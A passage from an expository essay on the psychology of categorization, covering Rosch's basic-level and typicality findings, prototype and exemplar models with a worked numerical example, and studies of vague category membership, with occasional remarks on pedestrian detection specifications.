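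Every car is a vehicle, so no cue can be better evidence for "car" than for "vehicle". If this sum used the same cues for both categories, the wider one would always score at least as high. Rosch and colleagues noticed this and explained in a footnote that their total, which is not a probability, is meant to reflect both how many attributes a category's members have in common and how rarely those attributes occur elsewhere. "Vehicle" scores low because its members share few attributes. "Sports car" has plenty of attributes, but other cars have most of them too, so each is a weak cue. The idea makes sense, but it depends on counting only the attributes that a category's members share.

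The experiments support the basic level better than the formula does. In one, 200 students listed attributes for names at three levels. After seven judges had checked the lists, "vehicle" had one common attribute, while car, bus and truck averaged 11.7 and narrower types such as sports car and city bus averaged 16.8. For furniture the corresponding numbers were 0, 7.0 and 7.8. The students responded to the words "vehicle" and "furniture", not to lists that included elevators and telephones, so the difference between "vehicle" and "car" doesn't depend on the doubtful items in the earlier experiment.

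Other experiments pointed to the same level:

- **Movements:** People described many of the same movements for using a chair, but hardly any for using furniture in general.
- **Outlines:** Two cars overlapped much more in outline than a car and a motorcycle did.
- **Average shapes:** Students could usually name the object when they saw an average of two outlines of the same basic kind. When the outlines came from different kinds of furniture or vehicle, they did no better than chance at naming the broad category unless they could still recognise one of the two objects.
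- **Recognition speed:** Students took 535 milliseconds to confirm that a picture matched a basic name such as "chair", against 591 for "furniture" and 659 for "kitchen chair".

The results on shape suggest that cars have a recognisable overall shape that vehicles as a class lack. An engineer writing a perception specification could reasonably expect to identify cars by shape in camera images, but identifying vehicles seems to require a list of shapes or some knowledge of what the objects are for.

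The basic level also depends on who is classifying. Rosch and colleagues expected the basic level for plants to be that of oak and maple, as anthropologists had reported from other cultures, but their student participants treated "tree" as basic. One participant, a former airplane mechanic, could list far more attributes of airplanes than the other students, described different movements for working on different engines, and pictured the planes from underneath. "Airplane" was a basic category for most of the students, but he could divide it into narrower categories that were just as informative to him.

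None of these experiments included "pedestrian", and it is not obvious where the word would fit. "Person" seems to be a basic category, since people have a familiar shape and share many attributes. But a person can become a pedestrian by getting out of a car, without changing shape. The findings about cars may therefore apply better to detecting people than to deciding which people are pedestrians.

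### What Rosch denied and withdrew

In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch (1978) rejected what readers often took these experiments to show, that people have a prototype of each category in their heads and compare new things with it. Her experiments had found judgements of typicality, and by prototypes she had generally meant the clearest cases of a category, as people judge them. She called talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction". A single prototype literally exists only in some artificial categories, where an experimenter starts from one pattern and makes variations on it.

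Rosch also denied that her findings were a theory of how people represent, learn or process categories. Someone might remember a set of examples, for instance, or keep count of how often each attribute occurs, and either method could produce differences in typicality. She thought the findings counted against a representation consisting only of necessary and sufficient attributes, but they leave many other possibilities open.

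Typicality also depends on context. Rosch thought it obvious that people would name different animals if asked for a typical African animal and a typical American pet. She suggested that when an experimenter gives no context, people assume whatever setting they consider normal for the object. The objects a person rates as typical in a classroom may not be the ones they would find typical on a building site or a motorway.

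Rosch's most important change of mind was about attributes. When she began the work on basic categories, she thought attributes were features of the world that people perceived. Then she looked more closely at what the students had written. They listed "seat" as an attribute of chairs, but it seemed nobody could identify a seat in the relevant sense without already knowing the object was a chair. They called a piano "large", which it is compared with other furniture but not with buildings. They wrote "you eat on it" for a table, which makes sense only to someone who knows a good deal about how people live.

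Defining a class by listing its parts can be circular. Suppose we say that a chair has a seat, a back and legs. A flat surface at knee height is a seat if it belongs to a chair and a top if it belongs to a coffee table. If we have to recognise the chair before we can recognise the seat, we cannot use the list to recognise the chair. A writer could avoid the circle by replacing "seat" with a description of surfaces and heights, but the students did not describe chairs in that way, and the results about shared attributes might not hold for such descriptions.

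It also complicates the evidence for family resemblance. People may describe things in ways that make their existing categories look tidy, and the attributes would then overlap partly because the categories came first. Rosch took this possibility seriously but still thought that the world limits how far it can go. Feathers and wings tend to occur together, whatever we call them. The experiments with letter strings also avoid much of the problem, since the students could recognise the letters before they learned any of the categories.

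### Sorting without category names

All the everyday categories in these experiments already had names. If family resemblance is a natural way to form categories, people should also use it when they have to make up their own. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, tested this with ten drawings of cartoon animals. The animals varied in the shape of the head, the number of legs, the markings and the length of the tail, with two possibilities for each. If we write each animal as a row of ones and zeros, one possible group was

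1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111

and the other was the same with the ones and zeros reversed. Every animal in a group matched its best example, 1111 or 0000, on at least three of the four features, but no feature was common to the whole group. Students had to divide the drawings into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural.

They all sorted the animals by one feature rather than by family resemblance, for example putting those with four legs in one group and those with eight in the other. If all four features are counted equally, the animals within each group were less alike, relative to the animals in the other group, than they would have been in the family-resemblance groups.

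Medin and colleagues had expected students to sort by family resemblance, and they tried hard to get that result. They added features, told students to use all of them, and replaced the animals with descriptions of people. They told other students that the animals came from two genetically related groups, and in one version pointed out the best example of each. Almost nobody produced the family-resemblance groups. When the experimenters gave each feature three possible values, so that no single feature would divide the drawings equally, some students measured tiny differences between tails of medium length and sorted by those. Eight of 41 students produced the family-resemblance groups, but only one of the eight gave an explanation that fitted the principle.

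The results changed when students could see a connection between the features. In one experiment, the items were descriptions of people, with traits such as "outgoing", "energetic" and "bold" on one side and "self-conscious" and "inhibited" on the other. When the wording of the traits varied, 10 of 14 students formed family-resemblance groups. In another experiment, the experimenters told students that half of a set of cartoon animals could fly, and 9 of 24 students formed family-resemblance groups, often explaining how different features would help an animal to fly.

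Medin and colleagues concluded that a family resemblance on the surface may come from something deeper that connects the features. Birds have wings, feathers and hollow bones, and these make more sense together once we know that most birds fly. A count of shared attributes, like Rosch and Mervis's score, leaves out such connections. Medin and colleagues' conclusion makes it less likely that people form categories by counting independent attributes. It doesn't undermine the correlations that Rosch and Mervis found, because a category can have overlapping attributes even if people did not form it by counting them.

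The sorting task has its own limits. Students saw all the drawings at once and had to make two equal groups, whereas a child meets cars one at a time and learns the word from other people. Medin and colleagues had not checked that the features were equally noticeable, although they doubted that this explained the results. They also cite experiments by Deborah Kemler-Nelson in which adults relied more on overall similarity when she encouraged them to learn less analytically. People may therefore pick up family resemblances without trying, even if they look for a simple rule when asked to sort.

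## Prototype and exemplar models of classification

Rosch left open what people remember about a category that lets them classify new things. Psychologists turned two possible answers into mathematical models of the probability that someone will put an item in a category. In the prototype model, a person compares the item with one summary of each category, usually the average of its members. In an exemplar model, the person compares it with every instance of the category stored in their memory, each of which is called an exemplar.

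### From features to probabilities

Both models start from items described by numbers, such as the height and width of an outline. Write x₁ for item x's value on the first feature, x₂ for its value on the second, and so on up to the last, xₙ. The distance between two items x and y is

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + wₙ|xₙ − yₙ|

The vertical bars mean that we ignore the minus sign of any negative difference. Each w is a weight for how much attention the person pays to that feature. This is called a city-block distance because someone walking through a grid of streets has to cover the east–west and north–south distances separately. Some versions of the models use the straight-line distance instead.

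The next step turns distance into similarity:

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y))

Here exp means raising e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets, and c is the person's sensitivity to differences. Identical items have a similarity of 1. If c is 1, each extra unit of distance cuts the similarity to 37% of what it was.

The two models differ in how they calculate an item's similarity to a whole class A, written S(x, A):

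- Prototype model: S(x, A) = s(x, p), where p is the average of A's members.
- Exemplar model: S(x, A) = Σ s(x, a), summed over every stored instance a of A.

If A and B are the only classes to choose from, the probability that the person puts x in A is

P(A) = S(x, A) ÷ (S(x, A) + S(x, B))

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed an exemplar model for features with just two values, such as yellow and blue. Their context model assigns each mismatched feature a similarity between 0 and 1, then multiplies these values to get the similarity of the two items. If the similarity of yellow to blue is 0.5 and that of a circle to a triangle is 0.2, a yellow circle and a blue triangle have a similarity of 0.1. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986 extended this to features that vary continuously. Similarities still multiply in the formulas above,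 because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

Medin and Schaffer thought multiplying similarities suited everyday concepts, and gave the mannequin as an example. It resembles a human being in many ways, but we are not tempted to call it one. If we added up the evidence, its many human features could outweigh the fact that it is not alive. If we multiply the similarities instead, a single factor close to zero makes the whole product close to zero. An exemplar model can therefore treat a feature as practically necessary even if no definition requires it.

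### A worked example

Suppose class A has two known instances, at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has two, at (2, 1) and (2, 3). Each pair gives an item's values on two features. A new item appears at (2, 0.9). Both features have a weight of 1, and c is 1.

The average of A is (2, 0) and the average of B is (2, 2). The new item has these distances and similarities:

| Compared with | Distance | Similarity |
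|---|---|---|
| Average of A, (2, 0) | 0.9 | 0.407 |
| Average of B, (2, 2) | 1.1 | 0.333 |
| A's instance (0, 0) | 2.9 | 0.055 |
| A's instance (4, 0) | 2.9 | 0.055 |
| B's instance (2, 1) | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| B's instance (2, 3) | 2.1 | 0.122 |

The prototype model uses only the two averages:

P(A) = 0.407 ÷ (0.407 + 0.333) ≈ 0.55

The exemplar model uses the four instances:

P(A) = (0.055 + 0.055) ÷ (0.055 + 0.055 + 0.905 + 0.122) ≈ 0.10

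So the prototype model makes A slightly more likely, while the exemplar model makes B much more likely. The results differ because A's average lies in a gap between its two instances. The new item is close to that average but far from both instances of A, and it is almost identical to one instance of B. Since similarity falls exponentially with distance, one very close instance counts for much more than two distant ones. Even an item at (2, 0), exactly on A's average, has only a 0.39 probability of being classified as A under the exemplar model, against 0.88 under the prototype model.

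Raising c widens the gap between the two models' predictions. When c is 5, the probability of A is 0.73 under the prototype model and almost zero under the exemplar model. If c keeps its original value but the person ignores the first feature, the exemplar model's probability for A rises from 0.10 to 0.44, because A's instances no longer seem so far from the new item. The prototype model's probability stays at 0.55, because the new item and both averages have the same value on that feature.

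An average may also be a poor summary when a feature comes in distinct kinds. Medin and Schaffer point out that people who have seen red and blue items do not act as if they had seen purple ones. For features like colour, Medin and Schaffer therefore take the prototype to have the most common value instead of the average.

### Medin and Schaffer's experiments

Before 1978, the main evidence for prototypes came from experiments in which people learned to sort patterns and then saw the prototype for the first time. They classified it about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had practised on. Several days later, they had forgotten more about the practised patterns than about the prototype. Both results suggest that people had stored an average of the patterns.

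Medin and Schaffer showed that an exemplar model predicts the same results. The prototype usually has more close neighbours in its own class than any other pattern does, so the model predicts high accuracy on it even if nobody has stored it. Medin and Schaffer represented forgetting as an increase in the similarity between different patterns. When they raised this similarity from 0.1 to 0.4 in an example, the predicted accuracy on an old pattern fell from about 90% to under two-thirds, while accuracy on a new one fell only to 69%. Accuracy on an old pattern is high at first because the pattern matches its own stored copy perfectly, but that match has less effect once other patterns also seem similar.

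To tell the models apart, Medin and Schaffer needed an item that was near the prototype but had the wrong neighbours. In their second experiment, 32 people learned to sort nine cards into two classes. The cards showed geometric shapes that differed in colour, form, size and number, with two possible values for each. If we write the values as ones and zeros, the classes were

A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111

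B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

Among the A cards, 1 is the more common value of every feature, so the prototype of A is 1111. The card 1110 differs from it in one feature and 1010 in two. According to the prototype model, 1110 should be easier to learn than 1010 however people weight the features, unless they ignore the second feature.

The exemplar model predicts the opposite. The card 1010 differs in only one feature from two other A cards, and it differs from every B card in at least two. The card 1110 differs in only one feature from one other A card and two B cards, so people should often mistake it for a B card. If we give every mismatch a similarity of 0.15, close to the values that Medin and Schaffer estimated, the context model predicts that people will classify 1010 correctly with probability 0.95 and 1110 with probability 0.80.

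People made an average of 3.3 errors while learning 1010 and 4.9 while learning 1110, as the exemplar model predicted. Across all nine cards, the context model's ranking of difficulty correlated 0.99 with the actual ranking, against 0.81 for a general model that includes the prototype model. The test after learning was much less decisive, because the difference between the two cards was no longer significant and the correlations were 0.81 for the context model and 0.79 for the general model.

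The task was also hard. Only 19 of the 32 people got through the nine cards without an error in the 16 attempts allowed. When Medin and Schaffer repeated the design with simple drawings of faces, only 14 of another 32 people succeeded within 32 attempts. The card matching 1010 again produced fewer errors, but the difference was significant only among those 14, all of whom also responded to it faster. There is good evidence that close neighbours matter when people learn these particular classes, but someone who struggles for half an hour to remember which of nine cards are A's may be doing something different from a child learning what a dog is.

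### Larger categories and earlier stages of learning

Smith and Minda (1998) developed this objection in *Prototypes in the Mist*. Experiments that favoured exemplar models typically used about four items per category, and the categories were not very distinct from each other. Researchers also tended to compare the models at the end of training, when people had seen the same few items many times. These conditions encourage people to memorise individual items.

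Their first experiment used two categories, each containing seven six-letter nonsense words such as "gafuzi" and "wysero". Thirty-two students each made 392 classifications, with feedback after every answer. For half of the students, every word shared at least four letters with the prototype of its own category. For the others, each category included one exception that shared five letters with the opposite prototype, so comparing it with the prototypes would put it in the wrong category.

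Smith and Minda fitted both models to each student separately and measured the squared error, so a lower number means a better fit. In the first 168 trials, the prototype model had an average error of 0.46 without exceptions and 0.49 with them, against 0.54 for the exemplar model in both cases. By the end of the experiment, neither model was significantly better. In a second experiment with 560 trials, the exemplar model was clearly better by the end, with an error of 0.20 without exceptions and 0.30 with them, against 0.43 and 0.65 for the prototype model.

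The prototype model's early advantage looks small, but is about as large as we could expect. When Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes, the prototype model fitted the simulated data better by 0.07. Its average advantage in the students' early trials was 0.065. The result is not entirely secure. In the second experiment, the early advantage was significant only for the categories with exceptions, and when Smith and Minda used smaller and less distinct categories, the exemplar model did better even early in learning.

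People seem able to learn in both ways. They may begin with a general impression of each category and later remember individual items, especially those that don't fit the impression. Defenders of exemplar models reply that shifts in attention can explain much of this without a second way of learning. Such shifts can have a large effect. In the worked example, ignoring one feature raised the probability of A from 0.10 to 0.44.

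In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda reviewed 30 sets of data from Medin and Schaffer's nine-card design. They argued that exemplar models fitted these data better only because the models reproduce people's advantage on items they have practised. When Smith and Minda added the same advantage to other models, those models did equally well. They also thought the results might apply to little beyond this design.

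Some models fall between the two extremes. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms, in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, reanalysed the same data with a model that allows a category several prototypes. A category with one prototype is an ordinary prototype category, and a category with a prototype for every instance is an exemplar category. "Vehicle" might be better represented by one prototype for cars and another for motorcycles than by a single average or a memory of every vehicle seen.

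### When people use rules

People can also classify by a simple rule, such as "long lines go in A and short ones in B". Students in Medin and colleagues' sorting experiments used a similar strategy when they divided cartoon animals by the number of legs. In *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (2006), Rouder and Ratcliff compared the use of rules with memory for examples and found that the evidence supports neither theory exclusively. People use rules when the items are easy to confuse and remembered examples when the items are distinct.

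An exemplar model requires people to remember individual items and tell them apart. Someone who sees dozens of lines that differ slightly in length cannot remember which line was which, so comparing a new line with stored ones does not help. They can still remember roughly how long a line must be to count as long. Words and familiar objects are easier to tell apart, so people can remember them individually. Rouder and Ratcliff suggest that people start with rules, gradually learn which features distinguish the items, and can then rely on remembered examples.

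Smith and Minda also thought that people change strategy as they learn, but proposed that they start with prototypes. They tested whether simple rules could explain their students' answers instead. The best rule using two letters had an average error of 1.14 with exceptions and 0.88 without, roughly twice the error of the prototype model. However, the comparison put rules at a disadvantage, because the prototype model had seven adjustable numbers for each student, while a two-letter rule allowed only a choice of letters. The averages also covered all the trials, not just the first few. And six-letter words are quite distinct from one another, so on Rouder and Ratcliff's account we should not expect people to keep using rules for them.

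### Photographs of animals and vehicles

Experimenters chose the features of the nonsense words and cards, but a photograph does not come with a list of features, which made it difficult to test either model on real objects. A neural network that classifies images converts each picture into a long list of numbers before it selects a label, and researchers can use these numbers as the picture's features to test the models.

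*Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017) applied this method to about 2,000 small pictures of birds and planes. It used a more flexible prototype model, in which similarity depends on the distance from the average and on how much the category varies:

S(x, A) = exp(−(x − p)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − p))

Here x and p are the lists of features for the picture and the prototype, and V is a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The expression in brackets is a squared distance that gives less weight to differences in directions where the category varies more. For a single feature with variance v, it is (x − p)² ÷ v. This weighting can change the result of our worked example. The instances of A vary widely on the first feature but not at all on the second, and the new item differs from them on the second. A prototype model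 that took account of this would put the item in B, as the exemplar model does.

In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) ran a much larger test with 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. Its ten categories are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. People assigned each picture to one of these categories, giving more than 500,000 judgements, or about 50 per picture. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains the proportion of people who chose each category for each picture, so the models had to predict people's disagreements as well as their most common answer.

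Battleday and colleagues found that the best predictions came from combining rich features with flexible psychological models. An earlier version of the paper, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), reported that simple prototype models outperformed exemplar models. The published version makes the milder claim that prototype models can do about as well. Either result is surprising because exemplar models had dominated laboratory research for thirty years.

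The prototype model's success is probably due partly to the features. The earlier version reported good predictions with features from two well-known image classifiers, but not with hand-designed features or with features from a network trained without labels. Training a classifier gives pictures with the same label similar features and pictures with different labels dissimilar ones. If each category forms a compact cluster, its average summarises it well and there is less to gain from remembering every instance. So the result shows that, given suitable features, a simple prototype model can predict people's choices, but it is weaker evidence that people store averages.

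*End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (2020) trained networks to learn the features together with the prototypes or exemplars, instead of taking the features from a finished classifier. It used one correct label per picture for training, then compared the networks' predictions with CIFAR-10H. The average error was 0.55 for the best prototype version and 0.57 for the best exemplar version, compared with 0.78 and 0.88 for ordinary networks. A mixture model, which can give each category several centres, had the lowest error, 0.45. This again suggests that one average per category is sometimes too few, though storing every instance may be unnecessary.

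Even these models simplify what similarity may involve. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, cautions against assuming that a prototype must be a point in a space, because spaces impose constraints that a prototype need not satisfy. For example, the distance from x to y in a space is the same as the distance from y to x, but people may find a toy car more like a real car than a real car is like the toy.

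A more serious limitation for machine perception is that everyone had to choose one of ten categories. The formula for P(A) has the same restriction, since the probabilities of the available classes always add up to 1. In the worked example, an item at (100, 100) is unlike any known instance, but the exemplar model still gives B a probability of 0.75 and the prototype model 0.88. A model whose only classes are pedestrian and cyclist has to divide its probability between them even when it classifies a plastic bag.

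The total similarity S(x, B) is more informative about such an item, because it is practically zero. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores using this total to explain typicality ratings. On that account, an item is typical of a class if it is similar to many stored members, whether or not it resembles members of another class.

### An exact function without a definition

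Neither model stores a classical definition. A prototype is a list of average or most common values, and a member of the class may differ from it on any of them. A set of exemplars doesn't state what its members have in common. For instance, no feature is common to all five of Medin and Schaffer's A cards, but people could learn to classify them, and the context model could predict which cards would be difficult.

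Each model is nevertheless an exact function. Once we have fixed the features, the weights, the value of c and the prototypes or exemplars, the formulas give one probability for every item we can describe with those features. To get a yes or no, we add a cut-off, such as putting an item in A if P(A) is above 0.5. The cut-off turns the model into a similarity rule, a rule that assigns items to classes by their weighted similarity to a prototype or to stored exemplars. In the worked example, the prototype model's rule puts an item in A if its second value is below 1.

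A similarity rule of this kind has a sharp boundary even if the everyday word it imitates does not. Where that boundary falls depends on everything we fixed in advance. Suppose we find one more instance of A, at (2, 0.5). The prototype model's probability that the item at (2, 0.9) belongs to A rises only from 0.55 to 0.59, but the exemplar model's rises from 0.10 to 0.43. A specification that used an exemplar model would therefore have to list its exact instances, because adding one can change how nearby items are classified.

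## Typicality and category membership

People often take Rosch's experiments to show that everyday categories have no definitions. Her experiments found that some members of a category are more typical than others, and it takes a further argument to get from there to the lack of a definition. The linguist Geeraerts (2016), in *Prospects and problems of prototype theory*, an article he first published in 1989, separates four claims that writers tend to run together:

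1. No single set of attributes is necessary and sufficient for membership.
2. The category has a family-resemblance structure, with overlapping groups of members.
3. Some members are better examples than others.
4. The edge of the category is blurred.

It is easy to see why these seem to belong together. If no single definition covers a category, we can still define parts of it, and the parts will probably overlap. Members in the overlap will seem more typical than the rest. Among the least typical items, it may become unclear whether something belongs at all, and a category with an unclear edge is hard to define. Geeraerts considers these links misleading, and he compares four words to show that the claims come apart:

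| | Bird | *Vers* | Red | Odd number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classical definition | Yes | No | No | No |
| Overlapping groups | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Better and worse examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blurred edge | No | Yes | Yes | No |

"Bird" has a clear boundary, since English speakers know that a penguin is a bird and a bat is not, even though a swallow is a more typical bird than an ostrich. No line in the spectrum separates red from orange, so the boundary of "red" is blurred. Geeraerts thinks "red" might still have a definition, such as being more like the colour of blood than like the colours of grass, a clear sky and so on.

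The Dutch adjective *vers*, roughly "fresh", applies to things that are new and to things in good condition, and fresh fruit is often both. Geeraerts treats these as two senses with separate definitions, because news can be fresh in the sense of being recent but not in the other sense. By contrast, people don't call a penguin a bird in one sense but not in another.

Some of the table is disputable. Hampton points out that all birds have feathers and no other creatures do, which would give "bird" a classical definition. But the argument depends only on the last column. Some odd numbers seem to be better examples than others, even though the category has a definition and a sharp boundary, so differences in typicality cannot show that a category lacks either.

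### Typical odd numbers

The evidence about odd numbers comes from Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman's *What some concepts might not be* (1983). They repeated two of Rosch's early experiments with four of the usual categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seem well defined (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

In the first experiment, people rated how good an example of its category each item was, and they gave graded ratings for the well-defined categories as well as for the others. Educated adults will say, for instance, that 400 is a better even number than 798, although both are divisible by two. In the second experiment, people confirmed that items belonged to a category, and they were faster with the better examples in both sets of categories.

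To check whether participants really thought that some numbers are more even than others, Armstrong and colleagues asked a new group whether membership of each category is a matter of degree. These people judged that categories such as odd numbers are well defined, but still gave graded ratings for them. They evidently took the two questions to be about different things. Someone can believe that 7 and 8,263 are equally odd and still find 7 the better example.

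Geeraerts repeats the linguist George Lakoff's explanation of why some odd numbers seem more typical than others. We tell whether a large number is odd by looking at its last digit, so the odd numbers below ten have a special importance. Hampton's more general explanation is that people who have to rate a list of items will use whatever difference they can find between them. John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but presumably not because it is more like other names.

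Armstrong and colleagues' results show only that graded ratings and response times cannot tell us whether "fruit" has a definition. Typicality is still meaningful for ordinary categories, where it seems to depend on similarity, as Rosch and Mervis's correlations suggest. Hampton and Wenchi Yeh found further evidence by asking people to rate the typicality of various birds and other items. People who rated a goose highly also tended to rate a turkey, which is a similar bird, highly, but this was less true of a pelican. We would expect this if people differ in how much weight they give to each feature, because the ratings of similar birds would then rise or fall together.

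### Disagreement about membership

Whether an item belongs to a category is a different question from how typical it is. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) measured both in *Natural categories*. Thirty Princeton students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, and repeated the task some weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were.

The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers. According to a passage quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, they changed their answers 22% of the time for these items, but less than 3% of the time for the best examples and the clear non-members. Carelessness alone would have affected the easy items too. Koriat and Sorka (2015) cite several later studies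 that also found inconsistency between people and within the same person.

In another study, described in *Nature of Categories*, Hampton found no obvious break between members and non-members. People narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and narrowly rejected sponges. They also only just counted seaweed as a vegetable and only just excluded tomatoes.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, used McCloskey and Glucksberg's data to examine how typicality relates to category membership. People were generally more likely to put an item in a category the more typical it was. Some exceptions involved unfamiliar items or items that people merely associated with the category. In others, an item's appearance suggested membership but its underlying nature did not, or the reverse. Looking like a member tended to raise an item's typicality, while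 having the right underlying nature tended to make people more likely to accept it as a member.

Typicality is useful evidence about membership near the edge of a category and much less useful further in. A penguin is a less typical bird than a swallow, but this gives us no reason to doubt that it is a bird.

Some of the disagreement is due to ignorance. Many people don't know what a euglena (a single-celled organism) is, so they cannot say whether it is an animal. But "woman" was also a borderline example of an animal, and unfamiliarity cannot explain that. In a later study, Hampton asked people why they had called some items intermediate. The most common reason (31%) was that the answer depended on how broadly one took the category. The next most common (25%) was not knowing enough about the item.

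Asking people to mark doubtful cases as doubtful may not give a specification a more stable boundary. Hampton and Bayo Aina had one group classify items with "yes" or "no" and another with "definitely yes", "possibly" or "definitely no". When people repeated the task a week later, 83% of answers were the same in the group with two options and 73% in the group with three. Having more options gives people more ways to change their minds, so the researchers also counted only moves into or out of "definitely yes". By that measure, 84% of answers stayed the same, about as many as with a plain yes or no. People were as unsure about where the definite cases ended as about where the category ended. Over 5% of answers went from one "definitely" to the other, and only one of 28 people never made such a change.

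Giving people a purpose did not make their classifications more consistent either. Hampton, Danièle Dubois and Yeh asked some people to classify items as if for a legal use, such as deciding which objects should be subject to import tax as furniture. They asked others to put things where most people would expect to find them. Neither group was told where to draw the line, and neither was more consistent than people given no purpose. The experiment did not include pedestrians, but it gives reason to doubt that people will agree about which objects are pedestrians once they know that the purpose is braking.

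These experiments are better evidence than typicality ratings are that people do not have definitions of furniture or vegetables in their heads. Someone who applied a fixed list of clear conditions to a familiar object would give the same answer twice. But a definition can contain vague words. People who agree that a bachelor is an unmarried man may still disagree about whether a boy of seventeen is one, because "man" is vague.

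Vague words may also have exact meanings that speakers only approximate, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds. Hampton explains that, on this view, disagreement about category membership is no more surprising than disagreement about how to rank rivers by length. But we can measure rivers to settle an argument about their length, and it is not clear what anyone could measure to settle whether bookends are furniture.

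### A core and a recognition procedure

Armstrong and colleagues outlined a theory that would explain how people can consider the concept of an odd number well defined and still rate some odd numbers as better examples than others. Like Smith and Medin, they divided a concept into a core, which determines membership, and a procedure for identifying members quickly from features that are easy to notice and usually reliable. Ratings and response times depend on the procedure, so they can be graded even if the core is a classical definition.

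"Grandmother" fits this theory well. The core is being the mother of a parent, which alone determines membership. To spot a grandmother, people may look for white hair, a rocking chair and home-made biscuits, but a woman of 38 with none of these may be a grandmother, and an old woman with all of them may have no grandchildren.

Hampton mentions Lakoff's argument that "mother" may itself be a prototype concept, because supplying the egg, carrying the child, giving birth and bringing the child up usually go together but need not. If different women do these things, people can disagree about who the mother is, and therefore about who the grandmother is. Jackson avoided this by specifying the genetic mother in his designation, but that meant choosing one of these conditions over the others.

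The main objection is that for most words nobody can say what the core is. We can state it for odd numbers and more or less for grandmothers, but not for fruit or furniture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a classical core brings back most of the problems of the classical theory, since definitions are as hard to find for the cores of concepts as they were for the concepts themselves. Armstrong and colleagues did not claim that the theory solved everything, and in the second part of their discussion they argued that lists of features are too poor to describe mental categories in general.

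The theory may also suit some categories better than others. The psychologist Malt suggests that concepts of natural kinds, such as animals and plants, have something closer to a core than concepts of artefacts do. People who wonder whether a television is furniture or an electrical appliance do so because the two categories have no clear boundary, not because they lack facts about televisions. Malt adds that people often cannot give necessary and sufficient features for natural kinds either.

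On another view, a category's core is more like a small theory of why its members are as they are than like a list of features. Hampton compares classifying this way to a doctor's diagnosis, which identifies the condition that best explains a patient's symptoms instead of counting how many symptoms match. If people classify things this way, they should sometimes reject the category that an item most resembles.

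### Judging against appearance

Lance Rips looked for such cases in experiments published in 1989. He reasoned that if people classify by similarity alone, they should never judge an object to be more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another.

In an experiment by Rips, which Hampton illustrates with coins and pizzas, people imagined a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. Quarters are all about the same size, but pizzas vary. Across all of Rips's category pairs, 63% of answers about membership favoured the category whose members vary, while 69% of answers about similarity favoured the category of fixed size. Answers about typicality were almost evenly divided.

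Hampton doesn't think this refutes similarity-based models. People may require more similarity for some categories than for others, and much more for a quarter than for a pizza. They could learn how much each category varies by seeing examples. Smith and Sloman found in 1994 that the difference between the judgements appeared only when people thought aloud while classifying.

In a second experiment, people read about a creature that starts out like a bird and turns into something like an insect. When hazardous chemicals had caused the change, participants judged the creature now more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal part of growing up, they judged the young creature more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. Only the cause of the change was different, so differences in how much birds and insects vary cannot explain the result. Hampton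 objects that each person answered the questions about category, similarity and typicality together, and may have felt that the experimenter wanted the answers to differ.

Frank Keil found in 1989 that children also go by more than appearance when deciding what something is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat.

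Adults do not always treat parentage as decisive. Hampton told people about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which looked and behaved just like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. Likewise, only a third thought that a fruit from an orange tree was really an orange when special growing conditions had made it look and taste like a lemon. Hampton suggests that the participants may have believed that a diet could change an animal's physical nature, or that they may not have been thinking about species at all.

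He argues that a prototype can include facts that nobody can see, such as parentage and internal organs, and give them a large weight. The skunk would then still be a skunk because it resembles other skunks in the features that carry the most weight. This is a reasonable defence, although it makes "similarity" so broad that few results could count against it. It also means that Rips's and Keil's cases do not establish that people have a definition of a bird or a skunk, though they do show that membership can depend on facts missing from a picture. For example, a vehicle must brake for a person crossing the road in a bear costume rather than for a dummy in a coat, even though the dummy looks much more like a typical pedestrian.

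### Facts that speakers do not know

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam argued for a more radical view, that a word's extension does not depend on what speakers have in their heads. He described another planet where the liquid in the rivers and lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Two people, one on each planet, could be exactly alike inside and know no chemistry, yet when they think about the liquid in their rivers, one is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Their recognition procedures are the same, so the difference must come from something outside the two people.

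Saul Kripke made a similar argument about names. Suppose all you have heard about Kurt Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. If it turned out that a man called Schmitt had made the discovery and Gödel had stolen it, your use of the name "Gödel" would still have referred to Gödel, not Schmitt, and you would have been wrong about him. Kripke concluded that a name gets its reference from a causal connection to its bearer, not from a description that speakers associate with it.

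Putnam's argument supports Rey's point that the conditions people use to recognise something need not be the ones that make it what it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes a similar view of concepts in general. A category might then have an exact condition for membership that no speaker could state, as gold once did.

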